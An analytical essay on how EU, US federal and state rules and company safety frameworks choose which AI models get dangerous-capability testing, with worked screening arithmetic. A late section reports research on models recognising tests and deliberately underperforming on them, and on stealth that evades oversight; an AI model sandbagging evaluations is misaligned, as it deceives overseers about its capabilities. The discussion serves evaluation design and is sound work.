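The system for designating models is new. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the scientific panel of 60 independent experts had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The duties themselves had already applied for a year. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers to report suspected breaches of the Act, but a provider below the threshold does not breach the Act by staying silent. The announcement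 names no designated model, so there is little evidence yet of how well designation works.

Since the same date the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. But Article 92, as adopted in 2024, lets it evaluate a model only to check a provider's compliance when documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks in a model already classified as posing them. It can't use the second power to find out whether an unclassified model should be classified that way. For that it would have to rely on public access, published weights or the provider's cooperation.

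Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold, in 2024, so three years could pass before these duties apply to it.

### The review of the EU threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when technological progress makes this necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of legislation that it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. This is much faster than amending the Act.

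In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts to inform this work. They cover compute thresholds, the definition of a general-purpose model, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach (European Commission, 2025). The studies present the experts' own views, which don't bind the Commission.

In their study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because the present one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the authorities should review it twice a year. Lennart Heim co-wrote the study, so it is not independent support for his earlier papers.

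A fixed threshold would meet the goal of covering 10 to 20 models only briefly. By Epoch AI's figures, the proposed threshold would go from covering about two models to about 30 within roughly 18 months. Erben and colleagues also consider a relative threshold, which they suggest tying to the overall trend among frontier models so that it depends less on one company's unusually large training run.

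They add that the threshold needn't be perfect, because the Commission can designate models below it. But raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would make designation more important, because the Commission itself would have to find every dangerous model between those levels unless the provider tested it voluntarily.

Another of their proposals could help with this. To catch providers that underreport compute, they would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported figure. Some of the flagged models would turn out to have accurate figures and unusually efficient training. A compute threshold misses these capable models, so the investigations could also supply candidates for designation.

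Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would identify high-impact capabilities more directly, by applying Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws to a varied set of existing benchmarks. The Commission could then apply the definition in Article 51 without relying on compute. But the method measures general capability, so it could underrate a model like Claude Mythos Preview, whose cyber skills were stronger than its general score suggested.

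The Commission's review of the compute threshold has moved slowly. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that listed the review among the year's priorities and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

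The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act left the timetable for the systemic-risk duties unchanged, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists no change to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so it appears to be still in force. If the Commission raises the threshold without refining the criteria for designation, it will depend more heavily on designation, which has the shortest track record of any part of the system.

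### American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

All frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must explain in the framework how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and they must publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out.

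SB 53 requires testing only indirectly, by making companies carry out the evaluations they promise in their frameworks. It does not prescribe a particular test or require a full evaluation of every model above the threshold. A company could therefore promise full dangerous-capability testing only for models that score above a certain level on a coding benchmark, much as Magic's policy does. The law would then hold the company to that trigger, even if it was badly chosen.

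Supporters of SB 53 justify leaving the choice to companies as a response to a dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to check their claims.

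Disclosure of this kind could gradually show which indicators companies use and how often the models they select prove dangerous, but not how many dangerous models they passed over, unless some companies also test models that their triggers didn't select. Companies below the compute threshold disclose nothing under the law, so it produces no evidence about their models.

Singer and colleagues describe later frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) as similar to California's SB 53 and inspired by it. States that copy California's approach put more emphasis on requiring developers to explain their testing than on requiring them to test.

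California's higher compute threshold also matters in practice. The table applies both thresholds to models discussed earlier, ignoring release dates and company revenue.

| Model | Approximate training compute in FLOP | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
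| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴, plus later training | No | No |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. If state officials were worried about a model like DeepSeek-R1, the legislature would have to change the definition to cover it.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The revenue test in SB 53 suggests a different approach, in which duties attach to a company rather than to individual models. A law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing power, and would require it to assess all its models, including small ones and ones it never releases.

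A rule that covered companies rather than individual models would avoid several difficulties with compute thresholds. Covering OpenAI would bring in its small reasoning models as well as GPT-5, without anyone having to estimate their training compute. The rule would also cover a powerful model used internally, which could cause harm if someone stole it or if it acted outside its developers' control.

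Companies are also easier to identify than models. Erben and colleagues note that the boundaries between models are blurring as developers fine-tune, merge and continually update their systems, and they treat some of the resulting difficulties as general problems with "model-focused" regulation. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together. A review of one model at a time could miss these capabilities, while a duty on the company could cover the whole system.

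But a rule about companies doesn't determine which models get a full evaluation. A large developer may have dozens of models and versions, and it can't run a months-long study on each. The company's staff therefore choose, and they know more about the models than any regulator but also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The law could require them to run cheap tests on every model and to record why they didn't fully evaluate some of them. That would make their choices easier to check, although they would still be choosing on incomplete evidence.

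Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can build. A start-up could pay for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with investors' money before it had sold anything, and SB 53 would not require it to have a safety framework. Spending on AI would be a better measure, though harder for outsiders to verify. A company could also move its training into a separate firm to stay under the revenue threshold, but SB 53 prevents the simplest version of this by counting the revenue of affiliates.

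Company-based duties work least well for capabilities that have already spread. A small company, a university laboratory or a single programmer can fine-tune an open-weight model, and no plausible company-size test would cover them all. The duties therefore suit the few developers that produce new capabilities first, and regulators still need a way to select individual models from everyone else. A size test alone would also cover large retailers and banks that train only modest models, which is a good reason to combine it with a measure of AI activity, as SB 53 does.

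### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government has instead chosen to decide which models are covered by testing their capabilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director determines, after consulting other officials, the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

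The rest of the scheme is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and they can help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for new models.

The classified benchmark works as a screening test, a simple first test whose result decides whether a more demanding step follows. It measures a hazardous skill directly, so it doesn't rely on training compute, which is only weakly linked to danger. It could also flag a model like Mythos Preview if the NSA allows enough attempts and computing power.

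But someone has to choose which models take the screening test before any results exist. The NSA can examine a released model, especially one with open weights, without its developer's help. Before release, the agency normally needs the developer to hand the model over. The order contains no compute threshold, benchmark score or other criterion that obliges a developer to do so. A developer that doesn't suspect that its model has cyber skills, or doesn't want to find out, can release it without submitting it. The benchmark therefore determines which models deserve closer attention only among those that someone has already submitted.

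Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy organisation, makes the opposite objection, that developers have too little choice. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, he points out that they can decline to give access but can't decline the label, which rests on a secret benchmark they can't see or contest. His objection is strongest for models already on the market. A developer that keeps an unreleased model to itself gives the NSA nothing to test, so it will probably avoid the label until release, when the main benefit of early access has gone.

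The 30-day access period is also shorter than officials first planned. Breaking Defense reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the White House adviser David Sacks welcomed the cut because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that the EU's code of practice lists as appropriate for most evaluations.

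The order also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking skills would not become a covered model. The selection may be narrower in practice. According to Semafor, people familiar with the matter told Politico that the government would look only at the most capable models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, officials use an unpublished ranking to choose which models to benchmark, and they leave out foreign models and small, efficient ones.

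### A secret framework and proposals for a public screen

The White House finished the framework by the start of August 2026 but had not published it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. At least one leading developer therefore volunteers its strongest model, but outsiders can't tell which models other companies held back.

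De Mooy doubts that participation is as voluntary as the order suggests. She writes that in the weeks before the framework was due, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that companies probably decided resisting would be worse for them than cooperating. Such pressure can get models tested without any legal trigger. But it works best on large American companies that depend on the government's goodwill, and nobody can predict when officials will use it.

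Semafor defends the secrecy. It argues that the framework is mainly a way for the government to learn early what new models can do, and that a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway because it could be valuable for both cyberattack and defence. It adds that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the secret standards may not contain much worth seeing. Keeping the test questions secret also makes contamination less likely.

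These arguments support hiding the test questions and the findings about particular weaknesses. They are less convincing as reasons to hide which kinds of capability matter or how many models the government has reviewed. De Mooy compares AI with export controls, where officials have long published simple limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. She proposes a public screen, based on compute or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review, followed by classified tests. She also wants a fixed time limit, release by default when it expires, written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly statistics.

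The comparison with encryption is limited because a company chooses the length of its encryption key but learns a model's cyber capability only by testing. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. A published capability standard could not give them that certainty, but a training compute threshold could. Because she acknowledges that compute has weaknesses as a trigger, she would combine it with dangerous-capability evaluations, checks for important changes after training, and attention to how widely people use a model and whether its weights are public.

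The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the benchmark and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Involving them would take extra time and staff. It could make the benchmark more accurate, but it would not cover models that developers chose not to submit.

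A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, could fill part of that gap. De Mooy reports that it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. If this kind of threshold were combined with the classified benchmark, models above it would have to take the benchmark, and their results would determine which needed more testing. Government testing of very large models would no longer depend on developers volunteering them. Models like DeepSeek-R1 would still be far below the threshold, so the NSA would have to look for them after release.

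## Staged evaluation

The NSA's classified benchmark could be the first step of a staged evaluation, a sequence of tests that require increasing resources, in which evaluators use each result to decide whether to run the next test. In the simplest version, they give many models a screening test that requires few resources and fully evaluate only the models it flags.

Staging eases the circularity problem because a cheap screening test needs little justification. Evaluators who can't spend a million dollars on a model that nobody suspects may well be able to spend ten thousand. But the screening test can miss a dangerous model, which then never gets the full evaluation.

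### What a screen saves and what it misses

In this invented example, 10 of the 200 models released in a year are dangerous. A screen costs $10,000 per model, catches 90% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The full evaluation costs $1 million per model and is assumed, for now, to make no mistakes.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
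| Flagged | 9 | 38 | 47 |
| Cleared | 1 | 152 | 153 |

Screening all 200 models costs $2 million and fully evaluating the 47 flagged ones costs $47 million, for a total of about $49 million. Fully evaluating all 200 would cost $200 million. The screen saves about three-quarters of that money but misses one dangerous model.

The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 1 ÷ 153, or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a model that nobody has screened. In general, if p is the share of all models that are dangerous, s is the screen's sensitivity and f is the share of harmless models it wrongly flags, then

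chance that a cleared model is dangerous = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The answer depends heavily on p, because a screen works best on a large group of mostly harmless models. If half of the 200 models were dangerous, the same screen would miss 10 of them and clear 80 harmless ones, so a cleared model would have an 11% chance of being dangerous. It would also flag 110 models, which would remove much of the saving. The most capable models may be closer to this case, since in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

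Even 47 full evaluations a year is about three times AISI's pace, so evaluators could add an intermediate test. Suppose it costs $100,000, catches 95% of the dangerous models that reach it and wrongly flags a quarter of the harmless ones. About 18 models would then get a full evaluation, and the total cost would fall to about $25 million. The expected number of missed models would rise from 1 to about 1.5, because each added stage is another chance to clear a dangerous model.

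### Why a screen should raise many false alarms

Evaluators usually have to choose the score at which a screen flags a model. A lower score catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. The score should be fairly low because, as with a compute threshold, the full evaluation corrects false alarms but no later step catches the dangerous models that the screen misses.

Suppose evaluators lower the cutoff score until the screen catches 98% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags half of the harmless ones. About 105 models then need a full evaluation, and the total cost rises from $49 million to $107 million. The extra $58 million catches 0.8 more dangerous models on average, at about $72 million each. That is expensive, but METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, the template for developers well behind the frontier, suggests defining a catastrophe as thousands of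 deaths or billions of dollars of damage. If a catastrophe cost $1 billion and catching the model would prevent it, the extra testing would pay for itself as long as a missed model had more than a 7% chance of causing one.

METR's template errs towards false alarms in two ways. Under the template, developers should set the limits on its cheap hazard benchmarks well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. It also calls for full evaluation of any model that reaches the limit on even one benchmark, or that the developer specially trained on chemical or biological data.

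The any-one rule can turn several mediocre tests into a sensitive screen. Suppose each of five tests catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, 99% of the dangerous models (1 − 0.4⁵) and 41% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9⁵) will be flagged by at least one test. Real benchmarks overlap, so both figures would be lower. METR leaves the limits blank for each developer to fill in.

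### When the screen is worse than evaluators think

Now suppose that the screen in the original example catches only 60% of the dangerous models and still flags 38 harmless ones.

| | 90% sensitivity | 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Models sent to full evaluation | 47 | 44 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Total cost | $49 million | $46 million |

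A screen that misses more dangerous models can look like the better bargain, because it sends fewer of them on to full evaluation and so costs less. Because of verification bias, evaluators won't see that it is worse unless they also test some of the models it cleared.

Random checks of cleared models work only if the full evaluation can detect dangerous models that the screen missed. Suppose the four missed models can do harm only with a software tool that neither test provides. Evaluators could then spend another $156 million on full evaluations of every cleared model and still miss all four. They would conclude that only six models were dangerous and that the screen had caught them all, and would report a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure was 60%.

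Staged evaluation misses more dangerous models when the two tests fail on different ones. If a screen catches 90% of dangerous models and a full evaluation independently catches 90% of those it receives, together they find 81%, whereas a full evaluation of every model would find 90%. If both tests fail on exactly the same models, staging also finds 90%, but evaluators have no way to discover the misses. Using different methods for the screen and the full evaluation therefore finds fewer dangerous models, but it lets random checks expose the screen's errors.

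### Stages in company policies

Company policies often describe several thresholds, but not all of them help developers choose which models to test. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes a common sequence in which developers first ask whether a model has capabilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and then whether training or releasing it is acceptable. Both questions come after an evaluation. The policies differ more in how they select models for evaluation.

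Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a two-stage process. The first stage, a leading-indicator assessment, uses benchmarks for six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. Microsoft runs these benchmarks on every model covered by frontier AI laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and on some models it has fine-tuned. It runs them during and after pre-training, after later training, and before release. Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment, in which evaluators test for the dangerous capabilities themselves and rate each one as low, medium, high or critical.

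Microsoft doesn't publish the score at which a model counts as having a frontier capability, so outsiders can't check whether a particular model should have moved on to the next stage. Its screen also has the usual weaknesses of using general benchmarks to predict danger. Microsoft considers these benchmarks the most useful early sign at present, but it plans to screen more directly for dangerous capabilities as tests improve.

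The legal criteria act as another filter, because they depend largely on training compute. A dangerous model would be caught only if it exceeded a legal threshold, did well on the general benchmarks and then showed its capability in the deeper assessment. If each step independently caught 90% of dangerous models, the three together would catch 73%.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google gives each new frontier model a full "critical capability assessment" before its first release outside the company, without screening it first. Google may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It screens later versions, and may choose to screen models behind the frontier, using facts such as the model's size and general benchmark scores. It may add light versions of its hazard tests. A later version gets another full assessment if it is materially more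 capable and Google believes that this could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

The full assessment includes early-warning evaluations, which test for specific threats and estimate how close a model is to a critical capability level, Google's name for a capability threshold. Google also defines alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates further and prepares a response. The framework's sections on these assessments and the capability levels give no scores for the alert thresholds, which can also depend on expert judgement.

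In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon commits to evaluating every frontier model before release, so it doesn't screen any out beforehand. It first tests the upper limit of a model's capabilities, using benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. If the model reaches a critical capability threshold, Amazon won't release it until further tests show that the safeguards are adequate. Amazon states these thresholds in words. For example, a model crosses the weapons threshold if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

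*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports both cheap and expensive tests of one of Amazon's own models, so the results give some idea of what a screen could miss. The automated weapons tests covered only biology and chemistry. Amazon also ran a study with nearly 800 participants together with an outside firm, Nemesys Insights. The study found that the model was below the overall threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring.

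If Amazon had used the automated tests to decide whether the study was necessary, it would have had no radiological score. The biology scores might still have led to a full evaluation. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 24% on BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols. METR's template lists 20% for GPT-4o and recommends a limit well below the scores of such reference models, so Nova 2.0 Lite would have exceeded the limit unless differences in scoring explain its higher result. A low limit can therefore make up for some of what a screen omits, if the full evaluation covers more dangers than the screen.

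NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* has a preliminary assessment and a detailed one. In its comparison of company policies, METR reports that NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. METR also lists NVIDIA's policy as one of three without capability thresholds. Intended use may help identify risks from ordinary customers, but it is a poor reason to exempt a model from misuse testing, because an attacker will ignore the intended use.

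Numerical cut-offs are unusual in these policies. METR says that Magic and xAI rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Public scrutiny of a cut-off could tempt a developer's staff to train models to score just below it, which is some reason to keep the cut-off private. But staff can do the same with a private cut-off, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest level any company had achieved across the criteria came to 54%. The review predates Microsoft's and Google's 2026 policies. It assessed the policies in general, so a low score doesn't show that a company's screening is poor, but it is a reason for caution about relying on written commitments.

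### Safety margins

Under METR's template, developers publish two kinds of score for each dangerous capability. The "early warning threshold" is the score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the higher score the developer would expect from a model that has it. The gap between them is a safety margin, and a screen should flag a model once it reaches the lower score.

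The margin has to cover two kinds of error. Evaluators may fail to elicit everything that a model can do, and the model may improve before they test it again. For a capability measured by the length of task that a model can complete, a simple rule is

alarm level = level of concern ÷ (elicitation gap × growth before the next test).

Suppose evaluators are worried about models that can complete 32-hour cyber tasks. They think a determined attacker could get a model to complete tasks twice as long as those it manages in their test, so the elicitation gap is 2. They test every six months, the longest interval that Microsoft allows between its leading-indicator assessments. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. The alarm level should then be

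32 ÷ (2 × 2.8) ≈ 5.7 hours.

If task length doubled every three months, the alarm level would be 4 hours.

The elicitation gap can be much larger than a factor of 2. AISI found that the best models could handle 14-hour tasks with a large token budget but only 2-hour tasks with a small one, a factor of 7. Evaluators who screened with the small budget to save money would need to set the alarm at about 1.6 hours, which the best models in AISI's study already exceeded. A cheaper screen can therefore raise the total cost, because its wider margin means more models need full evaluation.

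Google's alert thresholds are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may adjust the thresholds or test more often. It also acknowledges that other people may try much harder than its evaluators to draw out a dangerous capability. The exception is automated AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than it does, so for this danger it may also look at how much AI is speeding up its own work.

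If a model reaches an alert threshold and Google concludes that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, Google may update the threshold. This is reasonable, since an alert that comes much too early wastes effort. But a company close to a release date has an incentive to decide that the alert came too early, and outsiders can't judge the decision if they know neither the old threshold nor the new one.

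### A mathematical model of missed dangers

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a theoretical model to study how evaluators should divide their effort between tests for severe dangers and tests close to what today's AI can do. In the model, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and each test can detect one level. Evaluators take the highest level detected as their estimate, which may be too low because tests can miss a danger that is present.

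The quality of the tests at each level is their sensitivity rate, r. If the threshold is at level T and AI has reached level y, the probability that the tests have missed the crossing is

exp(−total of r between T and y),

where exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. Every level above the threshold gives evaluators another chance to notice that AI has crossed it, and more sensitive tests make better use of each chance.

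Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with weak ones that are a quarter as sensitive. In their paper's illustrations, danger eventually rises to level 10.

| How sensitivity varies along the scale | Chance of a miss with strong tests | Chance of a miss with weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, with the threshold at 5 | Close to zero | Just under 10% |
| Falls to 0.1 above level 6, with the threshold at 5 | About 10% | About 40% |
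| Falls to 0.1 above level 6, with a threshold well above 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

The 40% figure can be derived from the formula. The paper's results imply a rate of about 0.5 for the weak tests. Between levels 5 and 6 they contribute 0.5 × 1, and between levels 6 and 10 they contribute 0.1 × 4. The total is 0.9, and exp(−0.9) is about 0.41, or roughly 40%. The last row of the table shows that good tests for mild dangers barely help detect a severe one.

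Testing only for severe dangers has a different problem. When Bova and colleagues put nearly all the sensitivity above level 6, the strong tests still had a good chance of eventually detecting that the threshold had been crossed, but about one level later than with constant sensitivity. Until then, evaluators had little idea how fast danger was growing. They might see no warning signs, conclude that the threshold was far away and spend less on testing. They could also miss harm that occurs below the threshold.

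Testing only near the present frontier also fails. If evaluators underestimate current models and use that estimate to design the next tests, the new tests will be too easy and the error will grow. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. A screen that follows this advice would include some tasks that today's models can almost do and others that are well beyond them. Bova and colleagues also warn that evaluators who start late have to spend more in less time and know less about the trend.

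In their simulation of competition between AI developers, companies invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as the race to release new models intensifies. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but models eventually become too capable for them, and the error rises sharply just past the threshold. The early accuracy could easily mislead people into thinking they understood the danger.

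The theory also gives a rough safety margin. If test sensitivity r is constant, the estimate ends up about 1/r below the true level on average. This gap is half a level for the strong tests and two levels for the weak ones, so evaluators who use weak tests and are worried about level 5 should act when their estimate reaches about 3.

Bova and colleagues use these numbers as illustrations and have not fitted them to real tests. They assume that danger lies on a single scale and that tests never raise false alarms. When they considered applying the theory to published evaluations, they concluded that its assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice. The theory supports spreading effort across levels of danger, but evaluators can't use it to work out what share of a real budget should go to each.

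### How a screen misses a dangerous model

Weak elicitation is the simplest reason a screen might clear a model it would otherwise flag. Krishna and colleagues tested Nova 2.0 Lite on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges. The model solved four (10%) without guidance and six (15%) with it. A screen set to flag any model that solved at least five would have cleared it without guidance and flagged it with guidance. Later tests in realistic networks, some with a person assisting, still placed the model below Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks.

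METR's template calls for serious elicitation even in the less intensive first stage if the developer uses agent tasks. This includes trying several sets of supporting software and reading records of the model's work to look for simple failures. Microsoft lists its main elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning and extra tools, under the deeper assessment. A model that needs these methods to show what it can do might therefore never reach the stage where evaluators use them.

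A screen can also miss a dangerous model because its test is nearly saturated. Nova 2.0 Lite and the older Nova 1.0 Pro both scored about 82% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. But the newer model scored 29% on the much harder Virology Capabilities Test and 24% on BioLP-Bench, while the older one scored 15% and 11%. A screen based on WMDP-Bio alone would have missed this improvement. Microsoft tries to avoid this problem by using only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. But it will have to keep replacing benchmarks as models improve, which makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

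Finally, a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Bova and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 in which Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, measured how often leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind used deception to pursue a goal. The deception included deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests. Apollo had given the models their goals, so the experiments show that models can do this but not how often they would in ordinary testing. Apollo also found some evidence of deception without strong instructions to stick to the goal. Those models are now old, and Bengio and colleagues have since found that models distinguish tests from real use more often.

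If one in three dangerous models hides its ability from a screen that would otherwise catch 90% of them, the screen's sensitivity falls to 60%. In the invented example, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous then rises from 0.7% to 2.6%. That average understates the problem for the strongest models, which are probably the best at recognising tests. A clean result is therefore the weakest evidence for the models that evaluators most need to check. A high score is still informative, because a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one.

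One capability level in Google's framework could help evaluators decide when to distrust a screening result that shows no dangerous capability. The level covers stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about the setting in which the model is working). Google uses it to decide when to assess the risk that a model will undermine human control. Evaluators could also send any model that reaches this level to full evaluation, whatever its screening score, and fine-tune it on the dangerous task instead of relying on its answers to prompts. The model might hide these abilities too. A compute threshold is a useful backup because answering badly doesn't change how much compute was used to train the model.

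## When a changed model must be tested again

An evaluation covers one version of a model, used in one way. Developers then fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools, distil it into a smaller one or replace it with an updated version every month. They can't fully evaluate every version or rely on the first result indefinitely, so they need a rule for deciding which changes call for a new test.

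How long a result stays reliable depends on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's capabilities. If they fine-tuned the model on hazardous material and gave it a full set of hacking tools, a customer who later adds similar tools probably hasn't made it more capable than it was in the test. If they only typed questions into a chat window, almost any new tool could give it capabilities they didn't measure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI still treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. Even an unchanged model may therefore need another test eventually.

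A model may need testing again even if its weights haven't changed. Publishing a closed model's weights lets anyone fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, even though the release itself doesn't make the model more capable. OpenAI says that publishing weights, allowing customers to fine-tune a model, or adding significant features can bring an existing model back under its framework.

### Multiples and calendars

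Early company policies required a new evaluation once a model had changed by a stated amount, measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra training compute. Two companies added a time limit to catch improvements made after the main training run.

| Policy | Increase in effective compute | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | None given as a number |
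| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | Three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | Six months of accumulated improvement |

A retesting threshold set as a multiple of effective compute works only if the developer compares the new model with the last one it fully evaluated. Suppose a company updates its model every month, and each update raises effective compute by 50%. If the company compared each update only with the previous one, it would never measure an increase above 50%, even though effective compute would grow about fivefold after four updates.

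| Updates since the last full evaluation | Increase since that evaluation | Rules that now require a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | None |
| 2 | 2.3 times | Twofold |
| 3 | 3.4 times | Twofold |
| 4 | 5.1 times | Twofold, fourfold |
| 5 | 7.6 times | Twofold, fourfold, sixfold |

If the company compared each update with the previous month's model, the increase would always be 1.5 and none of the rules would apply.

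The time limit matters most when progress is slow. If monthly updates each raise effective compute by 10%, it takes 15 months to pass the fourfold mark, since 1.1¹⁵ is about 4.2. With a six-month limit, the company retests the model when effective compute has grown by a factor of about 1.8. But a time limit doesn't protect against a large jump one week after a test, so a company needs both rules and should retest as soon as either applies.

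New tools or better prompting can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, according to earlier research that Heim and Koessler cite. Even a fivefold increase would exceed the twofold and fourfold limits on growth in effective compute, but the company will record it only if it measures the model with the improvements in place. If it counts only the operations used in training, it will record no increase.

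A fixed multiple also ignores how close the model already is to a dangerous level. The safety-margin formula used for screening tests can be rearranged to give the growth that a developer can allow before it tests again:

allowed growth = level of concern ÷ (measured level × elicitation gap).

Suppose the level of concern is 32-hour cyber tasks, and a determined attacker could get a model to complete tasks twice as long as evaluators can. The model then reaches that level when evaluators can get it to complete 16-hour tasks. If it managed 4-hour tasks in its last test, its ability can grow fourfold before then, which takes eight months at one doubling every four months. If it managed 10-hour tasks, its ability can grow only 1.6-fold, which takes less than three months. Evaluators who used the same multiple to decide when to retest both models would test the weaker one too often or the stronger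 one too late.

### What replaced the multiples

OpenAI's current framework, dated April 2025, does not set a multiple of compute at which a model must be tested again. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based on training compute would miss such improvements. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is much stronger than V3 but shares its pre-training.

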